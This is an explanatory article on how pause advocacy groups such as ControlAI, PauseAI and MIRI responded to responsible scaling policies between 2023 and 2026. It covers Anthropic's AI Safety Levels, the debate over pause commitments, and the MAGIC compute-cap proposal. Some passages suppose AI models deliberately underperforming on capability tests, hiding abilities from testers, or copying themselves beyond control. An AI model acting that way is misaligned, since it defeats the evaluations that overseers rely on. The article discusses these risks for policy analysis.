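# How pause advocacy groups responded to responsible scaling policies, 2023–2024

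## Developer scaling policies and the groups calling for a pause in 2023

A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is a written rule that an AI company adopts for itself. In it the company fixes in advance which test results would oblige it to strengthen its safeguards, or to halt, before it builds more capable models. "Scaling" here means making models more capable, mainly by training them with more computing power and more data. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, put out the first such policy on 19 September 2023. ARC Evals, the evaluation group that had developed the idea and advised Anthropic on its version, published a general case for it a week later. (ARC Evals took the name METR at the end of that year.)

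The Future of Life Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), PauseAI, Conjecture and ControlAI all called for some kind of pause, meaning a halt to the training of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. A scaling policy can also lead to a halt, but the developer continues training until a test shows a danger that it cannot yet handle. Under a pause, the developer stops first and resumes training only when there is good reason to think the next model is safe.

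### How a scaling policy works

A responsible scaling policy sets out tests for dangerous abilities, the thresholds at which safeguards are required, and a commitment to halt if those safeguards are missing. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) gives the example of a future language model that could walk a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols for biological weapons. The developer would test for that ability and, on finding it, would need to be sure that no user could get such help from the model and that nobody could steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. If the developer could not prevent misuse, it would have to keep the model out of use, even among its own staff. If it could not prevent theft, it would have to secure the weights as well as it could and build no more models with that ability until its security was good enough.

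Anthropic turned this scheme into numbered tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories handling dangerous organisms. The policy covered only catastrophes, which Anthropic (2023) defined as events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that were directly caused by an AI model and would not have happened without it.

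| Level | What models at this level can do | What Anthropic committed to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could plausibly cause a catastrophe, e.g. a 2018 language model or a chess program | No special measures |
| ASL-2 | Show early signs of dangerous abilities, but too unreliably to be useful, or no better than a search engine. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, here | Security against opportunistic thieves, training models to refuse harmful requests, regular tests for signs of ASL-3 |
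| ASL-3 | Substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or show a low level of autonomy | Security that criminals and terrorists are unlikely to beat; no release until expert testers have tried hard to extract catastrophic help and failed |
| ASL-4 | Left undefined, with an early guess: models that become the main source of national security risk in some field, or that can copy themselves and survive in the real world | Definition and warning tests due before Anthropic trained any ASL-3 model |

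The policy requires two kinds of safeguards, and which kind is missing determines what Anthropic must stop doing. Containment measures, mostly security, must be in place before Anthropic trains or stores a model of a given level. Deployment measures must be in place before anyone uses the model, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could therefore be allowed under its policy to possess an ASL-3 model but not to sell access to it.

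Anthropic set a numerical threshold for judging whether a model had reached ASL-3 for autonomy. The model would attempt a set of tasks that would each take a human specialist roughly two to eight hours. The five sample tasks included writing a simple computer worm that runs on a language model and planting a hidden behaviour in an open-source model. The model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and it crossed the threshold if it passed half of the tasks. Anthropic gave no comparable figure for misuse. It was still working out with biosecurity specialists what to measure, and it conceded that there were disagreements at every level, from which threats were realistic to how much added risk would be meaningful.

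The timing of the tests matters because a model can grow past a threshold while it is still in training. Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", and also every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. Effective compute is a measure of computing power that also counts better training methods, by asking how much computing power the same model would have needed without them. Anthropic aimed to set the tests so that they would trip early, with a sixfold margin before the real danger. Say the warning trips at 1 unit of effective compute and the danger begins at 6. A model that passes at just under 1 will meet its next test at just under 4. It trips the warning there, with room to spare. (The margin is only as good as the guess about where the danger begins, and the policy's authors described the testing of dangerous capabilities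 as a young field.)

When a model trips a warning and the containment measures for the next level already exist, Anthropic applies them and continues training. If they do not exist, training stops while staff work out whether the test was too cautious. If it was, they write a better test, amend the policy and resume training. If the test was right and the model is close to the next level, training stays stopped until Anthropic has defined that level and put its containment measures in place. If the model has already passed the threshold, Anthropic immediately locks down the weights, and senior executives decide whether to delete them.

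Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford such a halt, and to have a designated officer report to the board each quarter on whether the company was keeping its commitments. The board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a say in choosing directors. Anthropic said it might also loosen the restrictions substantially, in consultation with governments, in an emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The company revised the policy in October 2024 and again, more drastically, in 2026.

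In its launch announcement, Anthropic described any pause under the policy as temporary. It argued that a company has a strong commercial reason to solve a safety problem if it cannot train its next model until it does. Anthropic hoped that if every leading developer adopted similar rules, competition would push them all towards better safety work, in what it called a "race to the top".

### The "pragmatic middle ground"

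The original version of ARC Evals' post *Responsible scaling practices* listed "A pragmatic middle ground" as its first reason for optimism about scaling policies. The policies were meant to appeal both to people who see extreme danger in AI and therefore want measures such as a moratorium, and to people who think it is too early to worry about catastrophe. ARC Evals reasoned that the two camps could disagree about how likely future dangers are and still agree to test for a specified dangerous ability and stop if it appears. Someone who thinks the ability will appear soon would expect an early halt, while someone who doubts it ever will would expect to give up nothing.

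By describing a "pragmatic" middle, ARC Evals placed advocates of a moratorium at one extreme, as far from the sensible centre as people who saw nothing to worry about yet. The word "pragmatic" also suggested that neither extreme was practical, although ARC Evals had offered no argument that a moratorium was unworkable or undesirable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was blunter. Explaining his company's policy on a podcast on 6 October, he described pausing as the most extreme version of the case for caution and added that this "extreme position doesn't make much sense to me either".

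On 26 October ARC Evals rewrote parts of the post. It changed "A pragmatic middle ground" to "Broad appeal" and recast the two camps as two audiences that a scaling policy was meant to satisfy. It removed a sentence calling RSPs "one of the most promising paths forward", along with a reassurance that good policies need not be "unduly burdensome". In their place it added that voluntary commitments would not be enough and that it did not intend RSPs as a substitute for regulation. The group explained in a footnote that it made the changes because readers had worried it would seem to be recommending conditional pauses over an immediate one, even if the immediate one "could be achieved globally and reliably". It added that its own staff held varying views on the matter.

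### The groups that wanted a halt

The demand for a pause had reached the public in March 2023 through the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that the physicist Max Tegmark co-founded in 2014 and heads as president. Its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not act. During the pause, developers and independent experts were to write shared safety rules, enforced by outside auditors, that would make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Ordinary AI research and the use of existing products could continue.

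More than 30,000 people had signed the pause letter by September, according to the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023). No leading developer had paused. The six months proposed in the letter ended on 22 September, three days after Anthropic's responsible scaling policy took effect and four days before ARC Evals published its post on such policies.

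MIRI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, dating from 2000, thought the letter too mild. For most of its history it had worked on the technical problem of making smarter-than-human AI safe, but in 2023 it made public communication its priority. Malo Bourgon became chief executive that year, with Nate Soares as president and the co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky as chair of the board. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME on 29 March that a six-month moratorium would be better than none, but that he had not signed because the letter asked for too little. In *Written statement*, to a US Senate forum, Bourgon (2023) set out MIRI's much stricter condition for going ahead, arguing that nobody should build smarter-than-human AI until there was a broad scientific consensus that it was safe. He thought that solving the underlying problem might take generations.

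Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold to start PauseAI as a protest movement in Utrecht in May 2023, and its first action was a demonstration outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, according to PauseAI's *About Us* page. It relies on volunteers and has since grown chapters in about a dozen countries. PauseAI US, led by Holly Elmore, is a separate organisation. The name came from the March letter, and the Future of Life Institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder, Goldman (2026) reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* for Fortune. The pause it proposes has conditions for ending but no end date. The October 2024 version of its proposal (PauseAI, 2024) called for a treaty that would ban training any general system more powerful than GPT-4 unless safety and democratic control were guaranteed. The ban would be permanent if the safety problem proved unsolvable. The proposal counted a model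 as more powerful if it had over a trillion parameters, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of a computer), or if its developer expected it to outperform GPT-4.

Conjecture was unusual among the groups calling for a pause because it was itself an AI business. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour started it in London in late 2021 or early 2022 (accounts differ) to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. At launch it listed venture investors including Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and by 2023 it had at least 22 employees. Leahy signed the March letter, then went further and pressed governments to pause development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

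He did so with ControlAI, a nonprofit under Andrea Miotti that formed in October 2023, in the weeks before an international AI safety summit in Britain. ControlAI's *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* describes the effort to stop governments from endorsing scaling policies at the summit as the group's first campaign. ControlAI was small, and even a later version of its *About Us* page names only nine staff. Miotti had previously been Conjecture's head of strategy and governance, according to a draft Wikipedia article. Leahy advised ControlAI while he ran Conjecture, and in March 2026, as Conjecture was winding down, he announced that he was becoming ControlAI's US director, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy* article. The two organisations were therefore hardly independent of each other when they made the same argument in the autumn of 2023.

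### From one company's policy to an industry practice

The main events in the spread of scaling policies fall within eight months:

- **19 September 2023:** Anthropic's policy takes effect.
- **26 September:** ARC Evals publishes its case for RSPs.
- **September:** the UK government asks leading AI companies to set out their safety policies.
- **27 October:** the government publishes the companies' answers.
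- **1–2 November:** the AI Safety Summit meets at Bletchley Park.
- **December:** OpenAI issues its Preparedness Framework.
- **May 2024:** Google DeepMind issues its Frontier Safety Framework.

Less than six weeks after Anthropic's announcement, the British government was recommending the same basic mechanism to the whole industry. Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, wanted the companies to publish their policies before the summit, and the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) sets out nine areas for them to cover. Most were familiar, such as testing models, protecting weights, reporting vulnerabilities, labelling AI-generated material and checking training data. The first was "responsible capability scaling", under which a company would state in advance which risks it would monitor, whom it would notify if it found them, and at what level of dangerous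 capability it would slow down or pause. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* says that these were only points of reference and that no company had to adopt them.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all answered. The press release of 27 October left out Inflection, but ministers named all seven companies in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In its answer, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed the government's support, pointed to its own commitment to pause, and said it would like every frontier developer to adopt such a policy. At the summit, 28 governments signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI.

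OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with fuller documents of their own, though neither company called its document a responsible scaling policy. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework graded models as low, medium, high or critical in four risk areas, including cyberattacks and autonomy. OpenAI would not release a model that scored above medium with safeguards in place, and would stop developing one that still scored critical. Google DeepMind called its thresholds "critical capability levels".

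## ControlAI's case against scaling policies

In the last days of October 2023, ControlAI set out its case against scaling policies in *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), a paper for government officials attending the upcoming Bletchley Park summit. Akash Wasil was Miotti's colleague at ControlAI, and Miotti still listed Conjecture as a second affiliation. The paper assumed that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, perhaps within a few years, and that the danger came from scaling rather than from AI in general. It gave five reasons why voluntary rules would not keep that risk down, then proposed an international AI project and a legal limit on computing power instead. ControlAI based its summit lobbying on the same material.

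The five objections vary in quality when read against Anthropic's policy. One is wrong as worded, and another repeats something Anthropic had already admitted. Part of the problem is that Miotti and Wasil used "RSP" for voluntary scaling rules under any name, so an objection could apply to ARC Evals' general scheme but not to the policy Anthropic had adopted.

### The burden of proof

In most dangerous industries, a company must show that a project is safe before it starts. Miotti and Wasil took nuclear power as their model, where a developer must convince the US regulator that a reactor will keep the added cancer risk to its neighbours below a fixed limit. They argued that scaling policies reverse this burden of proof by letting developers keep building larger models until auditors have clear evidence that a model is already dangerous. With a risk of extinction, they argued, that evidence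 would come too late.

Anthropic's policy did allow training by default. It treated a model as ASL-2 until a test indicated otherwise, and it did not require anyone to show that the next training run was safe. But "already dangerous" is an unfair description, because the tests were meant to give a warning well before a model became dangerous. After a warning, the burden shifted to Anthropic, which could not continue training until it had either found the test to be flawed or put the safeguards in place. Anthropic expected the expert testing before an ASL-3 release to take at least many dozens of hours on each dangerous topic.

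Wasil also argued the point in the comments on *We're Not Ready*, a post by Holden Karnofsky, who was then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and had worked with ARC Evals on the idea of RSPs. Karnofsky (2023) defended scaling policies as a compromise between people who disagree about the risks, though he would have preferred a worldwide pause. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president. As Wasil understood it, AI companies had refused any scheme that required them to prove safety, and advocates of RSPs had then settled for asking them to check for imminent danger. Wasil thought governments might be willing to start with something stricter.

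Another commenter answered that a good scaling policy does put the burden on the developer, which would have to make a strong safety argument before each risky step. The commenter thought Anthropic already had such an argument, though a simple one. It had tested its model for dangerous abilities and found none, so the model was probably safe. The commenter put the remaining risk below 1% while that argument applied. The argument would eventually fail, because a model might learn to underperform on purpose or its abilities might jump between tests.

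The disagreement is partly about what counts as proof. A negative test result is decent evidence about a model as weak as Claude 2, but much poorer evidence about a model that might understand it is being tested. Anthropic wrote that affirmative evidence of a model's safety was "generally not possible today", and Miotti and Wasil agreed that nobody knew how to provide it. Demanding such evidence in 2023 therefore meant demanding a halt, which Miotti and Wasil would have welcomed. One participant in a related discussion favoured moving the burden of proof to developers, but worried that researchers might need to scale to gather the evidence that would permit them to scale.

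### Oversight and enforcement

Miotti and Wasil also objected that under a scaling policy the company decides how to manage the risk, judges whether it has done so, and faces no penalty if it breaks its word. Anthropic had some internal checks. Besides the quarterly report to its board and trust, it promised to publish test results where possible and, by the time it reached ASL-3, to give staff a way to report breaches anonymously. The objection still holds on enforcement, because none of these measures let an outsider stop a training run, and the board that received the reports could also amend the policy.

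ControlAI overstated its next point, that a company could abandon its rules at its own discretion if it thought a competitor too dangerous. This is closer to ARC Evals' template than to Anthropic's policy. ARC Evals had suggested that a developer might continue scaling if it judged the risk from other developers unacceptably high and had exhausted other remedies, provided it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic reserved its 2023 clause for emergencies such as a rogue state scaling recklessly, and only where AI would help in defending against them. It also promised to argue its case in public as far as possible. A commercial rival that had merely pulled ahead would not have qualified, although Anthropic itself would have decided whether the clause applied.

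Defenders of scaling policies mostly agreed that voluntary rules were not enough. Karnofsky wrote that regulation would be necessary and should almost certainly be stricter than what companies impose on themselves. He supported the policies anyway, arguing that governments would treat them as a minimum if political support for regulation was strong, and that if it was weak, an industry habit of conditional pauses would still be much better than nothing. Wasil feared that governments would base laws on the policies and so make the permission to keep scaling part of the law.

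### Missing safeguards

No company in 2023 could provably remove a dangerous ability from a model, and none had a plan for controlling AGI. Miotti and Wasil cited Anthropic's ASL-4 as an example of an AGI-like level for which the company admitted it did not know what safeguards it would need. Their description of the level was slightly wrong, since Anthropic's early guess at ASL-4 was a model that beat the best humans in some areas of concern but not in all areas. But Anthropic did make the admission, and it was serious because one of the company's suggested criteria for ASL-4 was that releasing such a model without protections could kill millions of people.

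This is less clearly an argument against a scaling policy. If the policy forbids a developer to scale without certain safeguards, and those safeguards do not exist, the policy requires a halt. Their absence is a good reason to doubt that the company will comply, but that repeats the complaint about enforcement.

Miotti and Wasil added that no countermeasure could neutralise a model once a test had found it dangerous. Anthropic did have a crude one: it would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. That would work for a model that was dangerous only if the wrong people obtained it, but not for one that had already copied itself to other computers, so Anthropic would have to detect the ability to self-copy early.

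### Whether the policy could cause a pause

The weakest objection is that RSPs "do not require concrete commitments". Miotti and Wasil claimed that a company need not specify what it would do if it discovered that its model could develop biological weapons, or even whether it would pause. But Anthropic had written out a response for each case, and it told the British government that its commitment to pause was "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

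Wasil put the point more carefully under Karnofsky's post, in the copy on the forum LessWrong. He objected that Anthropic had not made clear under what conditions it would actually pause, for how long, or which safeguards would allow it to go on. (Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reprinted a version of the exchange in 2026 that leaves this first speaker unnamed, but a reply in the original thread identifies him as Akash.)

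Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, gave the sharpest answer. Earlier that month, in *RSPs are pauses done right*, Hubinger (2023) had welcomed pause advocacy but complained that it lacked a coherent policy, and had offered good scaling policies as the concrete proposal it needed. He now replied that Wasil clearly had not read Anthropic's document. He quoted its bolded commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever Anthropic's ability to scale exceeds its ability to follow its safety procedures, and listed its ASL-3 requirements on security and expert testing and its definition of an ASL-3 model. Hubinger thought Anthropic had stated these safeguards plainly, but he did not think they were enough to prevent an existential catastrophe.

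Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, agreed with Wasil. He thought the rules on deployment were real, but they governed the release of a model, and he was worried about the training of larger ones. The remaining commitments were security measures, which had nothing to do with how a model behaved and which Anthropic could carry out whenever it liked. He took a pause to mean that Anthropic wanted to continue scaling but was unable to, and he could not picture that happening. OpenAI had promised to spend a substantial share of its computing power on alignment research while it trained its next model, and he pointed out that nobody would call that a commitment to pause.

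Hubinger replied that if a model reached ASL-3 before the security was ready, Anthropic had to stop until it was. He conceded that this was a relatively weak commitment to pause scaling, and that much depended on how Anthropic would later define ASL-4. But he argued that a model just over the ASL-3 line posed little risk if it was not released. He also thought there was a reasonable chance that the security rules would force a pause, and suggested that someone set up a prediction market on the question.

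Habryka created a prediction market titled *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments (as of Oct. 28 2023) cause them to pause scaling for at least one month?* Traders at one point put the chance at 35%. Anthropic brought its ASL-3 protections into force in May 2025 without any publicly known month-long pause, and by April 2026 Mowshowitz found the market at about 0%.

Hubinger was right about what the text said, but Habryka was right about what it could do. Later testimony from inside Anthropic strengthens Habryka's case. Karnofsky, who joined the company full-time in January 2025, has said that staff disagreed about what the ASL-3 security standard meant. Some believed it required the weights to be safe from a technically sophisticated employee with authorised access, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others believed the standard didn't cover such insiders, and he thought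 Anthropic probably met that lower requirement. A company is unlikely to be held up by a requirement if it can decide what that requirement means.

The policy may still have had an effect without causing a pause. A defender of scaling policies had argued in 2023 that a conditional pause is meant to make a company finish its safeguards early, so that it never has to stop. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the policy with one such success. He believes Anthropic would not otherwise have made its models so resistant to attempts to extract help with chemical and biological weapons, because the work needed many teams with other priorities to cooperate.

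Anthropic only partly defined ASL-4, though Hubinger had said so much depended on the definition. When a critic claimed in 2025 that Anthropic had still not defined the level, Hubinger called this false and pointed to published thresholds for weapons and automated AI research, against which Anthropic had tested its Claude Opus 4 model. But an if-then rule must also specify what happens once a threshold is reached. Williams and Freund, researchers at the policy institute GovAI, found in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had never clearly defined the safeguards ASL-4 required.

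### The tests

Miotti and Wasil's last objection was that a scaling policy relies on complete lists of dangerous scenarios and dangerous abilities, and accurate tests for all of them. None of these existed, and users regularly discovered new abilities in models long after release.

Anthropic had admitted most of this. It did not expect its tests to be comprehensive and had concentrated on the catastrophes it thought most likely to come first. It wrote that nobody could put a true upper limit on what a generative model can do. It also wrote that training a model to refuse harmful requests might hide an ability from testers, and that a misaligned ASL-4 model might know enough to conceal what it could do. Anthropic's defenders answered that a developer only needs to notice the first dangerous ability before it fully arrives, and that a test with a safety margin can do this even if it would miss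 some later danger. This is a fair answer for abilities that someone has thought to look for, but it does not help with unforeseen ones. Another commenter worried that companies had more incentive to pass a test than to be safe.

Anthropic's tests proved inconclusive, an outcome neither side had described. Karnofsky recounts that Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He calls this situation a "grey zone" that might last a long time, and thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that a model would visibly cross.

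The episode supports Miotti and Wasil's doubts about testing, since years of work did not settle the matter. But Anthropic added the protections without waiting for proof of danger, so in this case it bore the burden of proof, which Miotti and Wasil said a scaling policy would remove from the company.

### A single project and a cap on computing power

The second half of *Taking control* proposes an institution, a number and a timetable, so Hubinger's complaint that pause advocates had no coherent policy does not apply to it. The institution, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), would be the world's only AGI project. Scientists from all the member states would work in a closed facility on an isolated network and study how to control powerful systems. MAGIC would also set and enforce limits on the computing power that anyone else could use to train a model. Miotti and Wasil wanted two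 limits, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which would divide all AI development into three tiers.

| Computing power used in training | Who could train the model | What they would have to show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above the "moratorium threshold", at first 10^24 FLOP | MAGIC alone | Compelling evidence of safety, to MAGIC's researchers and world leaders |
| Between the "danger threshold" and the moratorium threshold | Companies, under national regulators certified by MAGIC | Affirmative evidence that the risk of extinction is acceptably low |
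| Below the danger threshold, for which they gave no figure | Anyone | Nothing to MAGIC |

The cap of 10^24 FLOP would have ruled out a training run the size of GPT-4's. OpenAI did not publish how much computing power it used, but PauseAI's treaty proposal uses 10^25 FLOP as the threshold for models more powerful than GPT-4. Taking that figure as a rough estimate, the run would exceed the cap about tenfold, and it would still exceed the cap if the estimate were five times too high. It would therefore fall in the top tier, where it would be illegal whatever evidence of safety the company offered. A run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half the cap, would be legal, but if the danger threshold were below that figure, the company would first have to convince a regulator that it was safe.

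Miotti and Wasil described 10^24 FLOP as around the size of ChatGPT. That made the cap stricter than the March pause letter, because it would have stopped developers from training even another model on GPT-4's scale. Because better methods get more out of the same computing power, MAGIC would have to revise the figure over time. (The paper twice gets the trade-off backwards, warning that AGI might emerge outside MAGIC if the threshold were too low. A low threshold forbids more. The danger they had in mind comes from setting it too high.)

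For the middle tier, they gave examples of evidence a regulator might ask for. A company might have to explain how its model reaches conclusions, make a convincing case that the model cannot deceive people on its own initiative, or show that breaking its safeguards would cost an attacker more than, say, $100,000. They accepted that developers might have to invent new methods to meet such demands. Until someone did, the middle tier would have been nearly as closed to developers as the top one.

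The plan also included an emergency "kill switch", a system for governments to detect a dangerous AI system, raise the alarm and quickly halt its training or withdraw it from use. Officials would rehearse every few months, for example by having OpenAI take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. Miotti and Wasil wanted the United States or Britain to start with a national cap and kill switch. A second summit, six months after Bletchley Park, would consider a treaty, which most of the major AI powers would sign within a year. Countries that joined would get technical help from MAGIC, and those that refused would face sanctions and export controls on advanced chips.

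No such treaty followed. Karnofsky had meanwhile raised a problem that applied to the plan's first step. A pause in one country might send researchers elsewhere, and a ban on large training runs that did not restrict better methods or more hardware might lead to very rapid progress once it was lifted or evaded. Miotti and Wasil's answer was to make the cap global as fast as possible. They said less about who would restrain MAGIC. Its own researchers would help decide when the evidence was good enough for it to build something more powerful. Governments would oversee those researchers, but no independent regulator would.

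### Anthropic's version 3

The claim that a company would drop its rules under competition was not tested until October 2024, when Anthropic widened its emergency clause. Under the wider clause, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation. This was close to what Miotti and Wasil had described a year earlier. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, still opened by calling the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

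That language disappeared on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, begins with recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic no longer commits to pausing on its own if it cannot keep risks acceptable. It promises unconditionally to maintain its ASL-3 protections, but stronger measures, such as security that could keep a hostile state from stealing the weights, are now recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic previously started from a high standard that it might lower if competitors did not match it, whereas it now starts from a lower one and will adopt the stronger measures if others do or if it has a clear lead.

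In exchange, Anthropic committed to new disclosures. Every three to six months it will publish a Risk Report on its models, including internal ones that pose significant extra risk, and give its reasons for going ahead. It also publishes a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it describes as ambitious but not as hard commitments. Outside review of a Risk Report is mandatory only when the model is extremely capable and Anthropic has redacted a significant part of the report.

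Anthropic's main justification was competition. It argued that the level of risk depends on what all the leading developers do, and that if it slowed down alone, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could bring on a ruinous pause.

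Karnofsky led the work on version 3 and had pushed for the change for about a year. He puts less weight on competition and more on faults in the original design. The higher safety levels seemed to require protecting model weights from theft by a state, and Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant abilities within two years. He saw no way to achieve that security in that time without stopping development, perhaps for years, or slowing it nearly as much. He also felt "an enormous amount of pressure" inside the company to find that its models fell below the thresholds, though he did not think it had made unreasonable calls. He argued that a pause by Anthropic alone would make it look alarmist and encourage its rivals. He has not ruled out such a pause in the future, but thinks nobody can specify the right conditions for it in advance.

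Karnofsky also maintains that a voluntary pause was never a central aim of RSPs, which he had meant to spur work on safeguards and prepare the ground for regulation. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. In the comments under his post, Habryka wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Hubinger defended his 2023 writing, saying he had claimed that the conditions for a pause were clear, not that Anthropic would never change them. Habryka answered that a company has not committed to pausing if it can rewrite the commitment at any time. In his view, the real condition had always been whether Anthropic's leaders thought a pause was a good idea.

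On this point events have borne out Miotti and Wasil. Anthropic, which invented the most prominent scaling policy, gave up the policy's central promise before it had led to any known pause, and gave competition as the main reason. Miotti and Wasil were wrong only about the means, since Anthropic rewrote the policy in advance and explained why, rather than invoking an emergency in the middle of a race. Williams and Freund, who had never thought a pause likely, prefer the change to leaving in place a promise that the company would not have honoured, although they expect it to make the release of unacceptably risky models more likely. Habryka likewise thinks that Anthropic was right to abandon an unworkable policy and that people should still hold it to account for breaking its word.

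Version 3 lowered none of the safeguards then in force, and Karnofsky denies that Anthropic has gone ahead with a high-risk system, so the new version is not evidence that Anthropic had already built something it could not handle. The failure of a voluntary pause also doesn't make a compulsory one easier to bring about. Karnofsky thinks the past few years were a worse disappointment for the "pause now" movement than for his own, because he has seen roughly no political appetite for limiting the size of training runs. Habryka replied that he had never expected much, and that support for slowing AI down was about where he had thought it would be, or slightly higher.

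Regulation has so far followed neither side's plan. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and trace laws in California, New York and the European Union partly to those frameworks. This gives some support to Karnofsky's hope in 2023 that company policies would become a minimum standard for the law. But he says no government has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under set conditions. One commenter disputed this, pointing out that under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, developers may proceed only if they determine that the risks are acceptable. Developers make that determination themselves, using methods much like those in a scaling policy.

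## ControlAI's campaign at the Bletchley Park summit

ControlAI had only a few weeks to prepare its campaign against an endorsement of scaling policies at the summit. It later said that the major AI companies had united behind policies that looked cautious but would let them make their models more powerful without limit. In fact, Anthropic was then the only company with a full policy of this kind. But "responsible capability scaling" came first on the British government's list of topics for companies, so ControlAI had good reason to expect the idea to come up.

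### Press work and advertising

Connor Leahy of Conjecture told the Guardian that companies were trying to "capture" the summit and that the policy behind responsible scaling "is nothing". The second claim was too strong, given the detail of Anthropic's policy, but the first had more basis. The first item on the government's list had originated with ARC Evals and Anthropic, and the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several other companies as participants in the leaders' session on 2 November. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the event, *On the UK Summit*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and a number of trade unions made a similar complaint, signing a letter that called the summit a lost opportunity "dominated by big tech".

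The UK Government's published position was that it was not imposing anybody's policy. In its paper of 27 October, it wrote that it had drawn on universities, research institutes and civil society groups as well as companies, and warned that some of the measures might prove unworkable or undesirable.

ControlAI presented a cruder version of its case on an advertising truck, the back of which read "Responsible Scaling: No checks, No limits, No control". Its campaign website used the phrase "responsible scaling" as its address. Anthropic's policy consisted largely of checks, so "No checks" was wrong about it unless ControlAI meant checks by outsiders. The campaign also used a video of Paul Christiano, whose Alignment Research Center had set up ARC Evals, and one critic took this as a personal attack.

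The same critic suspected that Leahy and his Conjecture co-founder Gabriel Alfour were involved in ControlAI, because both had shared its posts on Twitter. The critic asked them to say so openly, arguing that people should know who is trying to change policy. The suspicion was reasonable, since Miotti and Wasil had disclosed Miotti's double affiliation in their paper, though the truck did not mention it.

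A separate group, the Campaign for AI Safety (2023), ran a few billboards in London calling for a pause on AI scaling. Shortly before the summit, it was still asking for donations to fund its advertisements, and it told supporters that ControlAI's London campaign was bigger. PauseAI demonstrated at Bletchley Park on the summit's opening day.

### The YouGov poll

ControlAI also commissioned a YouGov poll of British voters, conducted on 18 and 19 October, and published the results a week before the summit. ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) reports majority support for every regulation in the poll and gives the level of opposition to six of them.

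| Proposal | Support | Oppose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban deepfakes | 86% | 5% |
| Set up a global watchdog for AI | 78% | 8% |
| Make companies register large training runs | 74% | 8% |
| Regulate the creation of models, as well as their release | 71% | 9% |
| Limit models that people do not yet understand | 69% | 11% |
| Slow down the increase in AI capabilities | 57% | 24% |

Sixty percent also supported an international treaty to ban "smarter-than-human" AI, and 79% wanted technology companies to be liable for harm their products cause. About four in five voters of each main party had little or no trust in technology executives to make decisions about AI in the public interest.

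ControlAI's announcement gives neither the number of people interviewed nor the full wording of the questions. If the poll had 1,000 respondents, chance would shift a result of 60% by only about three points either way, too little to explain majorities of this size.

A more important limitation is that none of the published results concerns company scaling policies, so officials could not learn from the poll what voters thought of the policies ControlAI was campaigning against. Slowing the growth of capabilities, the item closest to ControlAI's own cause, was the least popular of the six and drew by far the most opposition.

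ControlAI was struck by how few people chose "don't know" on technical questions (18% on registering training runs) and took this as a sign of real support. Another explanation is that few members of the public had any reason to hold a view on training runs in 2023, and people who have not thought about a subject tend to agree with a proposal that sounds prudent, particularly if nobody mentions its drawbacks.

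Support for pausing AI varies widely across American polls. YouGov found 56% support for a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development in one poll and 80% in another. When Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, showed people arguments on both sides before asking their view, 51% supported a pause on AI research. AI Impacts, a research group that collected polls on the subject, cautioned that some of the organisations behind them might have agendas.

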